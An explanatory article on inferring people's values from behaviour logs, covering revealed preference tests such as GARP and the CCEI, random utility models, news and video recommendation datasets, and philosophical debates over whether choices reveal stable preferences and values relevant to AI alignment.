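# Inferring human values from behaviour logs with revealed preference theory and latent-profile models

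## Behaviour logs, choices, preferences and values

A behaviour log is a time-stamped record of what a person did on a digital service. The best logs also record the options the service showed them. News sites, shops and video apps keep such logs, and developers use them to train AI systems, most obviously recommender systems, which pick what each user sees next. Developers hope that a long enough record of what someone clicked, bought, watched and skipped will show what that person wants, and perhaps what they value.

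Researchers try to infer values from behaviour logs with two families of methods. Revealed preference tests, from economics, check whether a single ranking of the options could have produced all of a person's choices. Latent-profile models, from statistics, sort people into hidden groups whose members behave alike. Both methods are limited because a habit, or a layout that puts one item at the top, can leave the same log entries as a real preference.

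### What a log contains and what it leaves out

MIND, a public dataset from the Microsoft News website, has one of the simplest formats for a behaviour log. In the example row in Microsoft's documentation, a user opened a page at 10:22 on a November morning in 2019, was shown seven articles and clicked two. The rest of the row lists six articles that the user had clicked earlier.

Other logs are richer. Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues (2024), in *EB-NeRD*, released logs from the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet that have 17 columns, including reading time, scroll depth, device type and subscription status. Gao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *KuaiRand*, released logs from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, that record 12 kinds of response to each video. Viewing time is important there because videos play automatically on the app's most common screen, so there is no click to record.

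Even 17 columns leave out most of what one would like to know. The Kuaishou log covers 32 million videos and 27,285 users, who received about 11,800 recommendations each on average, so a typical user saw at most one video in 2,700. The log holds no information about that user's response to the rest, and those videos can't be counted as rejected because the user never saw them.

The log also has no column for reasons. The specimen entry from Ekstra Bladet has a reading time of 14 seconds and a scroll depth of 100 per cent. The newspaper's articles average about 360 words, too many to read in that time. Perhaps the reader skimmed, wanted one fact from the last paragraph, or found the headline misleading and looked for the point. A device code separates phones from desktops, but nothing in the row shows who was using the device.

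Exposure means the options that a service showed someone, including their order and presentation. Both news datasets list the articles in shuffled order. Kruse and colleagues shuffled them to remove positional bias, and this does stop a model from using position as a cue. But readers saw the original layout when they clicked, so any effect it had on their clicks remains in the data and can't be detected from the shuffled lists.

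### Why developers use logs anyway

Researchers use behaviour logs mainly because they often have no other data. News readers rarely rate articles, as Kruse and colleagues point out, so anyone modelling their interests has to work from browsing. Live experiments are an alternative, but they take time, cost money and may put customers off. Logs are a by-product of running the service, and they are very large. Gao and colleagues' log holds 322 million interactions. They list two earlier datasets for which researchers asked people to rate randomly selected items, and these hold 54,000 and 4,640 such ratings.

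Logs are also harder to fake than survey answers, at least in bulk. A person can claim a taste for opera by ticking one box on a questionnaire, but faking it in a viewing record means playing opera for several evenings. Software reduces that effort, though. Gao and colleagues had to remove robots from their sample, and Kruse and colleagues dropped readers with more than 1,000 clicks in three weeks to exclude abnormal activity.

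### One user, three readings

A news and video app might log the items it showed, their order, the clicks and the viewing time. Here are four evenings from the log of an invented user, Ines.

| Time | Items shown, in order | Clicked | Viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 21:02 | 1. Football highlights; 2. Election report; 3. Pasta recipe | Football highlights | 3 min 50 s |
| Tue 21:04 | 1. Football highlights; 2. Flood report; 3. Film trailer | Football highlights | 4 min 05 s |
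| Wed 21:01 | 1. Football highlights; 2. Interview with a minister; 3. Pasta recipe | Football highlights | 3 min 40 s |
| Thu 21:03 | 1. Football highlights; 2. Election report; 3. Film trailer | Football highlights | 3 min 55 s, then 8 min 20 s of football clips that started by themselves |

Ines may simply like football. If so, she compares the items on the screen, picks the one she likes most, and would still pick it if the app moved it further down.

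Or she has a habit of opening the app around nine and tapping the football clip because she tapped it yesterday. She may have chosen it with some care only the first time, months ago.

Alternatively, she may tap whatever the app ranks first. In that case, Monday's click may have led the app to put football first on Tuesday, and each later click would seem to confirm the app's prediction that she would choose football, even though the ranking caused the click.

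The difference between these explanations matters to the developer. If Ines taps whatever comes first, she would have opened the election report just as readily, and the four evenings of data contain no information about her interests. The developer could test this by moving the football clip to third place for a few evenings. If Ines keeps tapping the top item, ranking explains her clicks. If she scrolls down to the football, taste and habit both remain possible explanations, and the developer would need other evidence to tell them apart.

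Better prediction does not show which of the three readings is right, because all three predict the same future taps. In a contest that used the Ekstra Bladet logs, the best model that Kruse and colleagues tested ranked a clicked article above an unclicked one about 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random ordering. That is a strong result, but it does not explain why people clicked.

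### Four steps from log entry to objective

Getting from Ines's log to a system that serves her values takes four steps, and each needs its own assumption.

1. Log entry to choice: the entry records something that Ines herself did, on purpose, with known alternatives in view.
2. Choice to preference: she picked what she ranks highest, or missed it in a way that an analyst can describe.
3. Preference to value: what she ranks highest at nine in the evening is also what she would think worth her time on reflection.
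4. Value to objective: a number that a machine can maximise captures that value, and goes on capturing it once the machine starts maximising.

The last eight minutes logged on Thursday show how inferring a choice from a log entry can fail. Leaving a clip running takes no decision, and Ines may have gone to make tea. An analyst might still count the time as approval because she could have stopped the clips, and Gao and colleagues do treat viewing time as an important sign of satisfaction on screens of this kind.

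Suppose that at least the clicks in a log are choices. A preference is a person's ranking of options, and a revealed preference is the ranking an analyst infers from what the person chose when other options were available. *Debiasing or regularisation?* sets out the strong assumptions economists traditionally relied on to make this inference: people can rank any two outcomes, their rankings are consistent, irrelevant features of the situation do not change those rankings, and their choices reflect them. Behavioural research has since found that people systematically violate the assumptions of consistency and independence from context.

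When the assumptions hold, the analyst can summarise the ranking with a *utility function*, which assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. The analyst can test whether any such function fits a given set of choices by checking a condition called the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP).

People make mistakes when they choose, so the analyst also needs a *choice model*, the assumed rule, mistakes included, by which a person's preferences produce their choices. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) compare inferring preferences from behaviour to using sonar. A submarine commander needs physics to convert echo times into distances, because the speed of sound depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. Interpreting clicks also requires a theory of what produced them, even though they seem directly readable,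 and collecting more clicks does not provide that theory. Their example is an imaginary smart pantry that restocks whatever its owner eats. The owner cannot resist crisps, so they used to buy only small bags. The pantry orders large bags because it records that the owner eats crisps.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues describe an audit of Facebook, whose Feed ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. Feed ranked posts by friends of another race or religion lower, although users who answered a survey valued these posts about as much as those by friends of their own race or religion. The tool that suggests new friends showed no such pattern. They attribute the difference to automatic behaviour, since people scroll through posts without much thought but choose friends more deliberately. If they are right, even two features of the same site need different choice models.

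One person's log often contains too little data for these inferences, so analysts pool data from many people. A *latent profile* is an unobserved group, estimated from data, whose members are assumed to share a pattern of behaviour. Ines might be assigned to a group of people who watch football at nine. The grouping alone does not show whether they share a taste, a habit or just the same screen layout.

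A value is something a person considers worth pursuing or respecting on reflection, and it may or may not show in what they choose. Ines could care about being an informed voter and tap the football all the same. Economists have a related distinction. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, separate revealed preferences, the tastes that would account for someone's observed actions, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. Sometimes it is reasonable to treat the two as identical. Beshears and colleagues name five things that make a gap more likely: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices that trade the present against the future. A video app with autoplay has at least the first and the last of these built in. (All this supposes that Ines has a stable preference for the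 log to reveal. She may be making one up each time she looks at the screen, and researchers still argue about which picture is right.)

The step from value to objective produces a *reward function*, the numerical objective that developers train a learning system to maximise. For the app it might be minutes watched, and for a chatbot it might come from users' ratings of its answers. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a platform whose only aim is to make its users happy but which can observe only their behaviour. Each user in the model has a forward-looking side and an impulsive side that moves on to the next item before the forward-looking side can intervene. If users had no impulsive side, longer sessions would mean happier users, and maximising session length would be sensible. Once the impulsive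 side is included, a change that lengthens sessions can leave users better or worse off depending on the content, and it is hard to tell which from the behaviour the platform records. The result is theoretical and the two sides should not be taken too literally, but it shows that the problem remains even when the developer means well.

### Preferences in place of values

Research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, has mostly ignored the step from preference to value. Li (2026) states the implicit reasoning in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*: preferences are instances of values, so a system that matches people's preferences must also match their values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes this, arguing that preferences miss much of what human values mean and that a utility function cannot represent values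 that a person cannot weigh on a common scale.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to measure how widespread the substitution is. They started from four much-cited alignment papers, most of them about training on human feedback, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing and, because their reading time was limited, kept 94. Two annotators from the team then read each paper using a list of 13 questions.

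Of the 94 papers, 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, and 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them. Only 9 per cent based values on principles. Some form of utility maximisation appeared in 87 per cent, which Smart and colleagues do not find surprising, since the usual training methods build it in. Most of the papers (91 per cent) did not specify whose values they referred to.

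The counts are less reliable than they look. Smart and colleagues report agreement between annotators of around 85 per cent overall, but the 15 items in their table average about 70 per cent. Annotators agreed 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defines values, and roughly 85 per cent of the time on each of the questions about preferences and utility maximisation. The sample is also biased towards preferences, because papers that cite work on learning from human preferences tend to use preferences themselves. The 82 per cent therefore describes one influential line of research, and a survey of everyone who has written about AI and human values would probably give a lower figure. Even within that line, strikingly few papers defined what they were aligning AI to.

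The typical paper in the sample used comparison data rather than behaviour logs. Human raters, or other language models, compared two answers to the same prompt and marked the better one. Treating a human rater's log entry as a choice requires almost no assumption, since both answers are on the screen and the rater knows that the task is to judge them. Interpreting Ines's log requires the same three later assumptions, but the first one, that a log entry records a choice, is much less secure.

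## Testing whether choices fit a single preference ordering

If every entry in a log records a choice, an analyst can run a revealed preference test on the log. Economists developed these tests for shoppers who face prices and have a budget. The tests are easiest to follow in that setting, but app logs need a modified version.

### From WARP to GARP

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed that economists infer what people prefer from what they buy. A shopper who picks one basket when she could have afforded another reveals that she likes it at least as much as the other. Samuelson's *weak axiom of revealed preference* (WARP) rules out direct contradictions between her choices. If she buys basket A when she could have afforded a different basket B, she must never buy B when she could have afforded A.

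A shopper breaks the rule if she buys one apple and two pears on Monday, when an apple costs 1 and a pear costs 2, and then buys two apples and one pear on Tuesday, when the prices are swapped.

| | Cost of one apple and two pears | Cost of two apples and one pear |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, prices (1, 2) | 5 (bought) | 4 |
| Tuesday, prices (2, 1) | 4 (not bought) | 5 (bought) |

A shopper buys one basket for 5 on Monday and a different one for 5 on Tuesday, though each day she could have bought the other for 4. Monday's purchase implies that she prefers the basket with more pears, and Tuesday's implies the opposite. Her choices would make sense if she took a high price as a sign of quality, but the theory assumes that prices limit what she can buy without changing how much she likes it.

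WARP compares only two baskets at a time. With three or more goods, a shopper can buy A over B, B over C and C over A without any two purchases contradicting each other. Hendrik Houthakker's *strong axiom* (SARP), from 1950, also rules out these cycles, whatever their length. Crawford and De Rock (2013) point out in *Empirical Revealed Preference* that SARP does not allow for a common kind of indifference. Someone who finds two brands interchangeable may buy either when they cost the same, but switching between them violates SARP.

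Hal Varian's Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), from 1982, allows such ties. If pₜ is the list of prices at purchase t and xₜ is the basket bought, then pₜ·xₛ is what basket xₛ would have cost at those prices. Basket xₜ ranks at least as high as xₛ if pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ, and strictly higher if xₛ would have been cheaper. GARP rules out any chain of these rankings that leads from a basket back to itself and includes a strict ranking. The fruit shopper fails all three axioms because both of her rankings are strict.

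### Afriat's theorem

Anyone who maximises a utility function that increases with every good will satisfy GARP. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved the less obvious converse, that if a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, some utility function rationalises it, meaning that a person who maximised that function would have bought exactly these baskets. The result would be trivial without a restriction on the function, because a shopper indifferent between all baskets could have bought anything. Afriat therefore required *non-satiation*, which means that close to any basket there is another the shopper would like better.

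Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give the theorem as an equivalence. The purchases satisfy GARP if and only if there are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one pair for each purchase, such that

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of purchases s and t.

Here uₜ is the utility of basket t, and λₜ is the utility an extra unit of money gave the shopper at purchase t. Under the inequality, basket s can be better than basket t by at most the extra money it would have cost at purchase t, converted into utility. If basket s would have been cheaper than basket t, its utility must be lower.

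For the fruit shopper, Tuesday's basket would have cost 1 less than Monday's basket at Monday's prices, so its utility must be at least λ(Monday) lower. By the same reasoning, the utility of Monday's basket must be at least λ(Tuesday) lower than that of Tuesday's. No such numbers exist, because each basket would have to be worse than the other.

Now take a second shopper, who buys more of the cheaper fruit: two apples and one pear on Monday, one apple and two pears on Tuesday. He spends 4 each day, and the other basket would have cost 5. The inequalities hold with both utilities at 0 and both λs at 1. An analyst can build a utility function from these numbers by giving any basket x the lowest value of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) across the purchases. For a apples and b pears that comes to

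U(a, b) = the smaller of a + 2b − 4 and 2a + b − 4.

Both of his baskets score 0. Every basket he could afford on Monday satisfies a + 2b ≤ 4, and every basket he could afford on Tuesday satisfies 2a + b ≤ 4, so none of them scores above 0. His purchases therefore maximise this function within his budget on each day.

A function built this way is always continuous, strictly increasing and concave (roughly, each extra pear adds no more than the last one did). So if any non-satiated ranking fits the purchases, a concave function does too, and purchase data of this kind can't show whether each extra pear really adds less to someone's enjoyment. The test takes little computation because the inequalities are linear in the unknown numbers.

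### Measuring how badly a shopper fails

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and a single inconsistency among 50 purchases is enough to fail it. Economists usually want to know how serious the inconsistency is, and the standard measure is Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index* (CCEI). To compute it, an analyst shrinks every budget by a factor e when comparing baskets, so that the chosen basket counts as preferred to another only if the other cost at most e times what the shopper spent. The CCEI is the largest e at which no contradictions remain.

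The fruit shopper spent 5 each day and rejected a basket that cost 4. For any e above 0.8, the shrunken budget is more than 4, so both strict rankings hold and contradict each other. At e = 0.8, the budget is exactly 4, so neither rejected basket is strictly cheaper than it and the contradiction disappears. Her CCEI is therefore 0.8. For longer records, *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) describes a binary search that repeatedly checks GARP at a value of e and narrows the range.

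The *money pump index* measures how much a trader could earn from the same inconsistency, as a share of the shopper's spending. The trader buys two apples and one pear for 4 at Monday's prices and sells them to the shopper for 5 on Tuesday. The trader then buys one apple and two pears for 4 at Tuesday's prices and sells them to her for 5 when Monday's prices return. The trader earns 2 in total and the shopper spends 10, so the index is 20 per cent.

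Houtman and Maks proposed a simpler index in 1985, the size of the largest subset of purchases that satisfies GARP. For the fruit shopper it is one purchase out of two. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, objects that this discards a purchase even if it breaks the axiom by a trivial amount. He prefers to calculate an efficiency level for each purchase. He tried this on the purchases of 38 long-term patients at a New York state hospital, who earned tokens and spent them on goods such as cigarettes, milk and dances. The relative prices of these goods changed by up to a factor of four over seven weeks. Nine patients violated GARP, but only 14 of the weekly purchases needed any adjustment, and only one of those fell below 90 per cent efficiency.

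Read carefully, a CCEI of 0.8 means that there is some utility function for which, at every purchase, no basket costing 80 per cent or less of what the shopper spent would have been better. Varian describes the index in terms of waste, which suggests that she wasted 20 per cent of her money. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, argues against this reading. Wasting money means missing a cheaper way to reach some goal, and if no utility function fits the choices, the goal is unclear. He gives an example of two purchases that cost 1 each and have a CCEI of 0.8. Buying each basket at the other purchase's prices would have cost 1.3 in total instead of 2, a saving of 35 per cent. The CCEI and the money pump agree on 20 per cent for the fruit shopper only because her two days mirror each other.

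Echenique also shows that the CCEI can miss how often someone is inconsistent. He imagines Alice and Bob, who each have two conflicting sets of tastes. Alice acts on one set in nine of ten periods, while Bob alternates, yet both have a CCEI of 0.8. A developer who used the CCEI to decide whose logs to trust would treat them alike. The Houtman-Maks index separates them because it depends on how many purchases must be removed to make the rest consistent, which is one of ten for Alice and five for Bob.

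### Could a random shopper have passed?

Passing a consistency test means little if almost any behaviour would pass. The test's power is the probability that it rejects behaviour that preferences did not produce, which researchers usually represent with random choice. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces this idea to Gary Becker, who in 1962 considered consumers choosing at random on their budget lines. In 1987 Stephen Bronars turned it into a benchmark that simulates shoppers who pick a point on each budget line, with every point equally likely, and counts how many fail the test.

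The fruit prices show how weak a short test is. Suppose each simulated shopper has 5 to spend on Monday and 5 on Tuesday, and picks a basket at random from each day's budget line. One third of the baskets on Monday's line would also have been affordable on Tuesday, and one third of those on Tuesday's line would also have been affordable on Monday. A shopper fails only by picking a basket from both of these thirds, which has a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so eight out of nine shoppers with no preferences would pass. Adding budgets quickly strengthens the test, since 25 budgets give 300 pairs of purchases that could conflict.

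Two purchases can test whether a shopper's choices fit a single preference ordering only if their budget lines cross. Suppose that prices stay the same and the shopper has 5 to spend one week and 10 the next. Whatever she buys for 10 was out of reach when she had 5, so her first purchase reveals nothing about how she ranks the later basket. No preference cycle can form, so every possible pair of purchases passes the test. Household spending records can come close to this case when incomes rise faster than relative prices shift.

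*Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) shows how widely the power of tests can vary within one study. Random choices had a 43 per cent chance of passing one of its tests and about a one in ten million chance of passing the strictest. Reinhard Selten's measure of predictive success corrects for this by subtracting the pass rate of random choices from the pass rate of the people in the study. The first test would score 0.17 if 60 per cent of people passed it, and the strictest would score 0.20 if only 20 per cent did. The strictest test would then be better evidence for the theory, even though most people failed it.

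However, people don't choose baskets at random, and doing better than random choice does not rule out more plausible explanations. A shopper might always spend half his money on apples and half on pears out of habit, without ever comparing baskets. With 4 to spend, he buys two apples and one pear on Monday and one apple and two pears on Tuesday, exactly like the second shopper. He would pass GARP at any prices because his rule produces the same purchases as maximising the number of apples times the number of pears, so GARP has no power to detect his habit.

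### What passing leaves open

Both the utility function built from Afriat's inequalities and the product of apples and pears explain the second shopper's purchases. They differ on baskets he has never been able to afford, so two days of purchases can't settle which is right. For example, the constructed function gives five apples and no pears a utility of 1 and the baskets he bought a utility of 0, so he should prefer the five apples. The product gives them 0 and 2 respectively, so he should prefer the baskets he bought.

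Crawford and De Rock explain that an analyst can put inner and outer bounds on a shopper's indifference curves (the sets of baskets the shopper likes equally), and that these bounds tighten as the analyst observes more purchases. Finite data therefore narrow down a shopper's preferences without fully determining them, which this literature calls partial identification.

Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2018), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, report a proof by Beigman and Vohra that if the utility function may be any increasing function, no finite number of purchases guarantees useful predictions of future choices across all the ways future prices might vary. Guarantees become possible once the analyst restricts the function, though the purchases may not show whether the restriction is true. For example, if utility is a weighted sum of the goods, the amount of data Zadimoghaddam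 and Roth's algorithm needs grows roughly with the square of the number of goods.

Testing for consistency also doesn't measure whether the choices are good for the chooser. Someone who buys crisps every week and always regrets it can still satisfy GARP. At most, passing the test supports inferring preferences from choices, and inferring values from those preferences still needs justification.

### Menus in place of budgets

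Ines, the invented app user, chooses videos from a short menu instead of a price list and doesn't pay for each one, but the same basic idea applies. If she clicks football when the election report is also on the screen, she reveals that she ranks football higher, and the analyst looks for cycles as before. *Choice and Market Design* (2021) proves that if any ranking explains a set of menu choices, the ranking read directly off those choices also explains them, so the analyst doesn't need to search through every possible ranking.

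Ines clicked football on all four evenings, so her choices contain no cycle. If we treat the football highlights as the same item every night, and likewise the other items, four screens of three items allow 81 possible click patterns, of which 37 contain no cycle. Someone who clicked at random would pass the test about 46 per cent of the time, so it has moderate power against random clicking. It has no power against the explanation a developer should worry about most, which is that she always tapped the top item. Football was always at the top, so someone who did that would pass every time.

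The flood report and the interview with a minister each appeared once. An item that appears on only one menu can never be part of a cycle, because Ines cannot choose it on one menu and pass it over on another. Budget lines that never cross create the same problem, which is serious for news and video apps because most of their items are new. An analyst can group items into categories such as "football" to create repetition, but that assumes Ines ranks all football clips alike.

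Ties are also harder to handle without prices. In a shop, buying one basket when another was strictly cheaper reveals a strict preference, because the shopper could have bought the cheaper basket and something extra. A choice from a menu without prices doesn't show whether the preference is strict. If Ines clicks football on Monday and the election report on Thursday from the same screen, she may have contradicted herself, or she may like them equally. An analyst who rules out ties will overcount violations, but allowing unlimited ties makes the test impossible to fail, because someone indifferent between all the options could choose any of them.

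Users can click several items, like the Microsoft News reader who opened two articles out of seven. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) gives two interpretations of such a choice. Either the reader finds the two articles equally good, which is the traditional interpretation, or she can't compare them, perhaps because one is more useful and the other more fun. In the second case, a single ranking can't represent her preferences, so the analyst needs a separate utility function for each quality.

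The usual form of the CCEI works by shrinking budgets, so it does not apply to choices made without money. The Houtman-Maks index still works because it only counts choices. Dziewulski and colleagues note that even with prices, a perfect utility maximiser can violate GARP if every good comes only in whole units, as products in an online shop usually do. The problem disappears if she can also spend money on at least one divisible good.

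### Random utility and the logit formula

The alternative is to expect some inconsistency from the start. In a *random utility model*, each option i has a stable utility vᵢ, but at the moment of choice a random error is added to it, and the person picks the option with the highest total. If the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the probabilities follow the *logit* formula:

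P(i) = exp(vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ), where the sum runs over everything on the menu.

Normally distributed errors give a related model called probit. Suppose Ines's utilities are 2 for football, 1 for the election report and 0 for the pasta recipe. The logit formula then gives click probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. If every evening's menu were like this, the chance of her clicking football four evenings in a row would be about one in five, and an occasional click on the recipe would be consistent with these utilities.

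A GARP test assumes no error, so every cycle counts against the theory, even one caused by a wrongly recorded price. A logit model assumes that choices always contain error with a particular distribution. Any sequence of clicks then has some positive probability, so a log can fit the model badly but never contradict it. The analyst does get numerical utilities and predictions, which is why the approach is popular in machine learning. But doubling every utility has the same effect on the probabilities as halving the errors, so a large gap between two options could reflect either strong feelings or just consistent clicking. And if Ines is tapping whatever comes first, her clicks will look like a strong taste for football in a logit model without a term for position.

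Predicted choices also depend on the assumed distribution of the errors. In the logit formula, the ratio between two options' probabilities doesn't depend on which other options are available. Adding a second, nearly identical football clip with utility 2 therefore raises football's combined share from 67 to 80 per cent, even though it offers Ines almost nothing new. Banzhaf (2026), in *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program*, criticises random utility models for related reasons. They imply that adding an option always raises a person's expected utility, even if the option is worse in every respect than an existing one.

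Banzhaf begins with GARP and adds only as much error as the data require. He applies this method to a survey in which residents of the southern Appalachians chose between packages of ecological improvements, and finds that 97 per cent of the choices fit without any error. The average error is worth about $0.75, compared with about $75 in a conventional logit model of the same survey. This suggests that the logit model greatly overstates the role of chance, although an error-free fit is easier to achieve when each household makes only a few choices. Because Banzhaf assumes less, his estimate is also less precise. He can place the average household's valuation only between $44 and $210, while the logit model gives $49.

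He also proves that a person with fixed tastes who makes mistakes can generate the same data as a person who makes no mistakes but whose tastes fluctuate from moment to moment. A developer would want to correct for the mistakes but go along with the fluctuating tastes, and can't tell from choices alone which of the two produced the data.

### Recent uses in machine learning

Researchers have begun to apply GARP to AI models as well as to people. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) instructed GPT-3.5 Turbo to divide 100 points between two goods at 25 different sets of prices. They repeated this 100 times in each of four domains, including risky assets and food. The model was more consistent than people who did the same tasks, with average CCEIs above 0.997. But its scores dropped markedly when the researchers quoted prices as points per unit instead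 of units per point, although the budgets were unchanged. Scores also dropped markedly when the model had to choose from 11 fixed options instead of a continuous budget. Rewording the prices should not change choices that follow a fixed preference ordering, so the high scores are weak evidence that the model had one. High scores from people tested in a single format should be treated with the same caution.

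Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, suggests using such tests in training. A developer would generate budget problems, collect a model's answers and penalise it by 1 minus its CCEI, which requires no human labels. He warns that the CCEI can equal 1 even though GARP fails, if a rejected basket cost exactly as much as the chosen one. Drawing prices at random from a continuous range makes such ties extremely unlikely. Andrews notes that a coherent model may still pursue terrible goals, so he proposes the penalty as a supplement to other training signals.

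Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, use revealed preference theory to predict human choices. In their experimental data, 154 people each divided a budget among three goods at 50 different sets of prices. Only 20 of them satisfied GARP across all 50 choices, and the average CCEI was 0.87. Aguiar and Kashaev generated 50,000 artificial consumers whose purchases satisfied GARP, and trained Chronos-2, Amazon's general forecasting model, on their histories. They then used the model to predict each real person's later choices from the first 35. Its error was 31 per cent lower than that of Chronos-2 without this training for the next choice, and 17 to 18 per cent lower over the next 5, 10 or 15.

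The theory therefore helped to predict the participants' choices, even though 87 per cent of participants violated it. Consistency may not be the reason, however. The artificial consumers also spent exactly their budgets, and the original model may not have learned that a higher price means fewer units for the same money. Training a third version on artificial consumers who spent exactly their budgets but violated GARP would separate the two effects, but Aguiar and Kashaev report no such comparison.

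Over ten choices, the retrained model predicted 121 people better and 33 worse. People with higher CCEIs were easier to predict, but the correlation was only 0.46, and Aguiar and Kashaev conclude that the index is not reliable enough to identify in advance whom the model will suit.

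## Whether stable preferences and values lie behind choices

Someone whose choices pass a consistency test behaves as if guided by a single ranking of the options. But they may not actually hold such a ranking, or may hold one that later changes. This matters because developers use logs of past behaviour to decide what a system should do in situations the logs don't cover.

### A summary of choices or a cause of them

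Paul Samuelson began the revealed preference programme in 1938, hoping to do without preferences altogether. Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that most economists of the time thought utility unmeasurable, so Samuelson tried to derive the laws of demand from purchases alone. He did not plan for the programme to lead back to utility functions, but Afriat's theorem gives economists a way to construct them from purchases.

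An economist can use that recipe without taking any view of what a preference is. Behaviourists do take a view, which is that preferences in economics are only patterns in choice. When a behaviourist writes that Ines, the invented app user, prefers football to the election report, she means that Ines would tap football in some situation where the report was also available. (Off duty, Beck notes, she can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean what everyone else means.)

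Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend this approach in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2011). They argue that brain scans and questionnaires can neither confirm nor refute economic models, because economists built those models to explain choices. In their view, economists can use choice data to decide between two models that predict different choices, and don't need to decide if the predictions are the same.

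Mentalists think preferences are real states of mind that combine with beliefs to cause choices. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare them to electrons, which physicists accept as real although nobody has seen one. For the philosopher Daniel Hausman, a preference is a person's overall ranking of the options, based on everything she considers relevant. On this view, Ines's taps are evidence of her preferences but may mislead. She can also have preferences about things she never gets to choose, such as who wins the election.

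### The same spoonful, two preferences

The main argument against behaviourism is that people sometimes make choices based on false beliefs. In an example that Beck takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Sam eats a full spoonful of wasabi paste because he thinks it is avocado cream. Suppose his friend Priya, who loves wasabi and knows what is in the bowl, eats a spoonful too. A log of the meal would record the same choice for both of them, and a system trained on it would wrongly infer that Sam likes wasabi.

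One argument against equating preferences with choices is that people with different preferences can make the same choice. Suppose Sam and Priya both choose a dish containing wasabi, but only Priya likes wasabi. Sam might not have known it was in the dish. On this view, inferring a preference from a choice requires knowing what the chooser believed.

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that beliefs matter but rejects the conclusion because she thinks the economist has described the options wrongly. Sam chose what he took to be avocado cream and Priya chose wasabi, so they made different choices. Under Thoma's rule, a description of the options should agree with the person's beliefs about them and include any perceived feature that would change their choice. She calls this a limited mentalism, in which the economist must consider people's beliefs but doesn't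 need to know their motives.

Beck doubts that Thoma's rule keeps motives out of the description. Sam presumably also had a belief about the colour of the bowl. An economist following the rule would include the flavour and leave out the bowl's colour, because only the flavour affects what Sam eats. But it affects what he eats because he cares about it. Beck argues that the economist therefore needs exactly the information about motives that Thoma hoped to avoid. A behaviourist could answer that she can find out which features matter by varying them and watching what Sam does, without asking why. That seems right, but it requires experiments, and most logs come from services that did not run any.

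Both sides now agree that the analyst has to know what the person thought the options were. For anyone working with logs, this matters more than the remaining disagreement. A news log may contain the headline a reader tapped, but not what she expected the article to say.

A second argument against behaviourism is that a preference can't cause a choice if it is the same thing as the choice. Economists often explain a choice by citing a preference, but on the behaviourist view this amounts to saying "Ines tapped football because she tapped football". In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2020) replies that explanations don't have to cite causes. A theory can also explain many separate facts by bringing them under one pattern, as a utility function does when it fits hundreds of choices.

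The value of that reply depends on what one wants to use the pattern for. In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma supports behaviourism with the example of someone who drinks coffee on ordinary days because she likes the taste, but tea before an important meeting to calm her nerves.

A consistent ranking has to cover options as specific as "tea before an important meeting", and people rarely form attitudes to anything so specific. Beck imagines an economist who has watched this person only on ordinary days, when she chooses coffee. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea would fit the record perfectly, but it would misrepresent what produces her choices and wrongly predict coffee before her next important meeting.

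Even if a preference also covers what the person would choose on meeting days, as a behaviourist can say, those choices are not in the record. The economist has to predict them, and the obvious way is to hypothesise about why she drinks coffee. Whatever the merits of behaviourism in economics, a developer whose system will face new situations needs such hypotheses.

### Preferences made up on the spot

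People may often have no stable ranking of options behind their choices. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic ran experiments with pairs of bets, one offering a good chance of a small prize and the other a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but set a higher selling price on the riskier one. Neither answer is obviously the real preference. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for one, and that how they are asked affects the result.

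Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, asked students whether they would buy various products for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the highest price they would pay. Students with above-median digits named prices 57 to 107 per cent higher than the rest. The random number influenced the general level of their prices, yet nearly all students still offered more for the better of two similar products.

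This complicates consistency tests, because someone who starts from an arbitrary valuation and then adjusts sensibly for quality and quantity can appear to have settled tastes. The experiment concerned prices, though, and many people who have no firm idea what a bottle of wine is worth to them in dollars may still know whether they like wine.

Economists who accept that people make mistakes often try to work out what someone would have chosen had she reasoned correctly. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* objects that this approach treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. If people construct their preferences as they choose, correcting for their mistakes may not reveal any underlying ranking.

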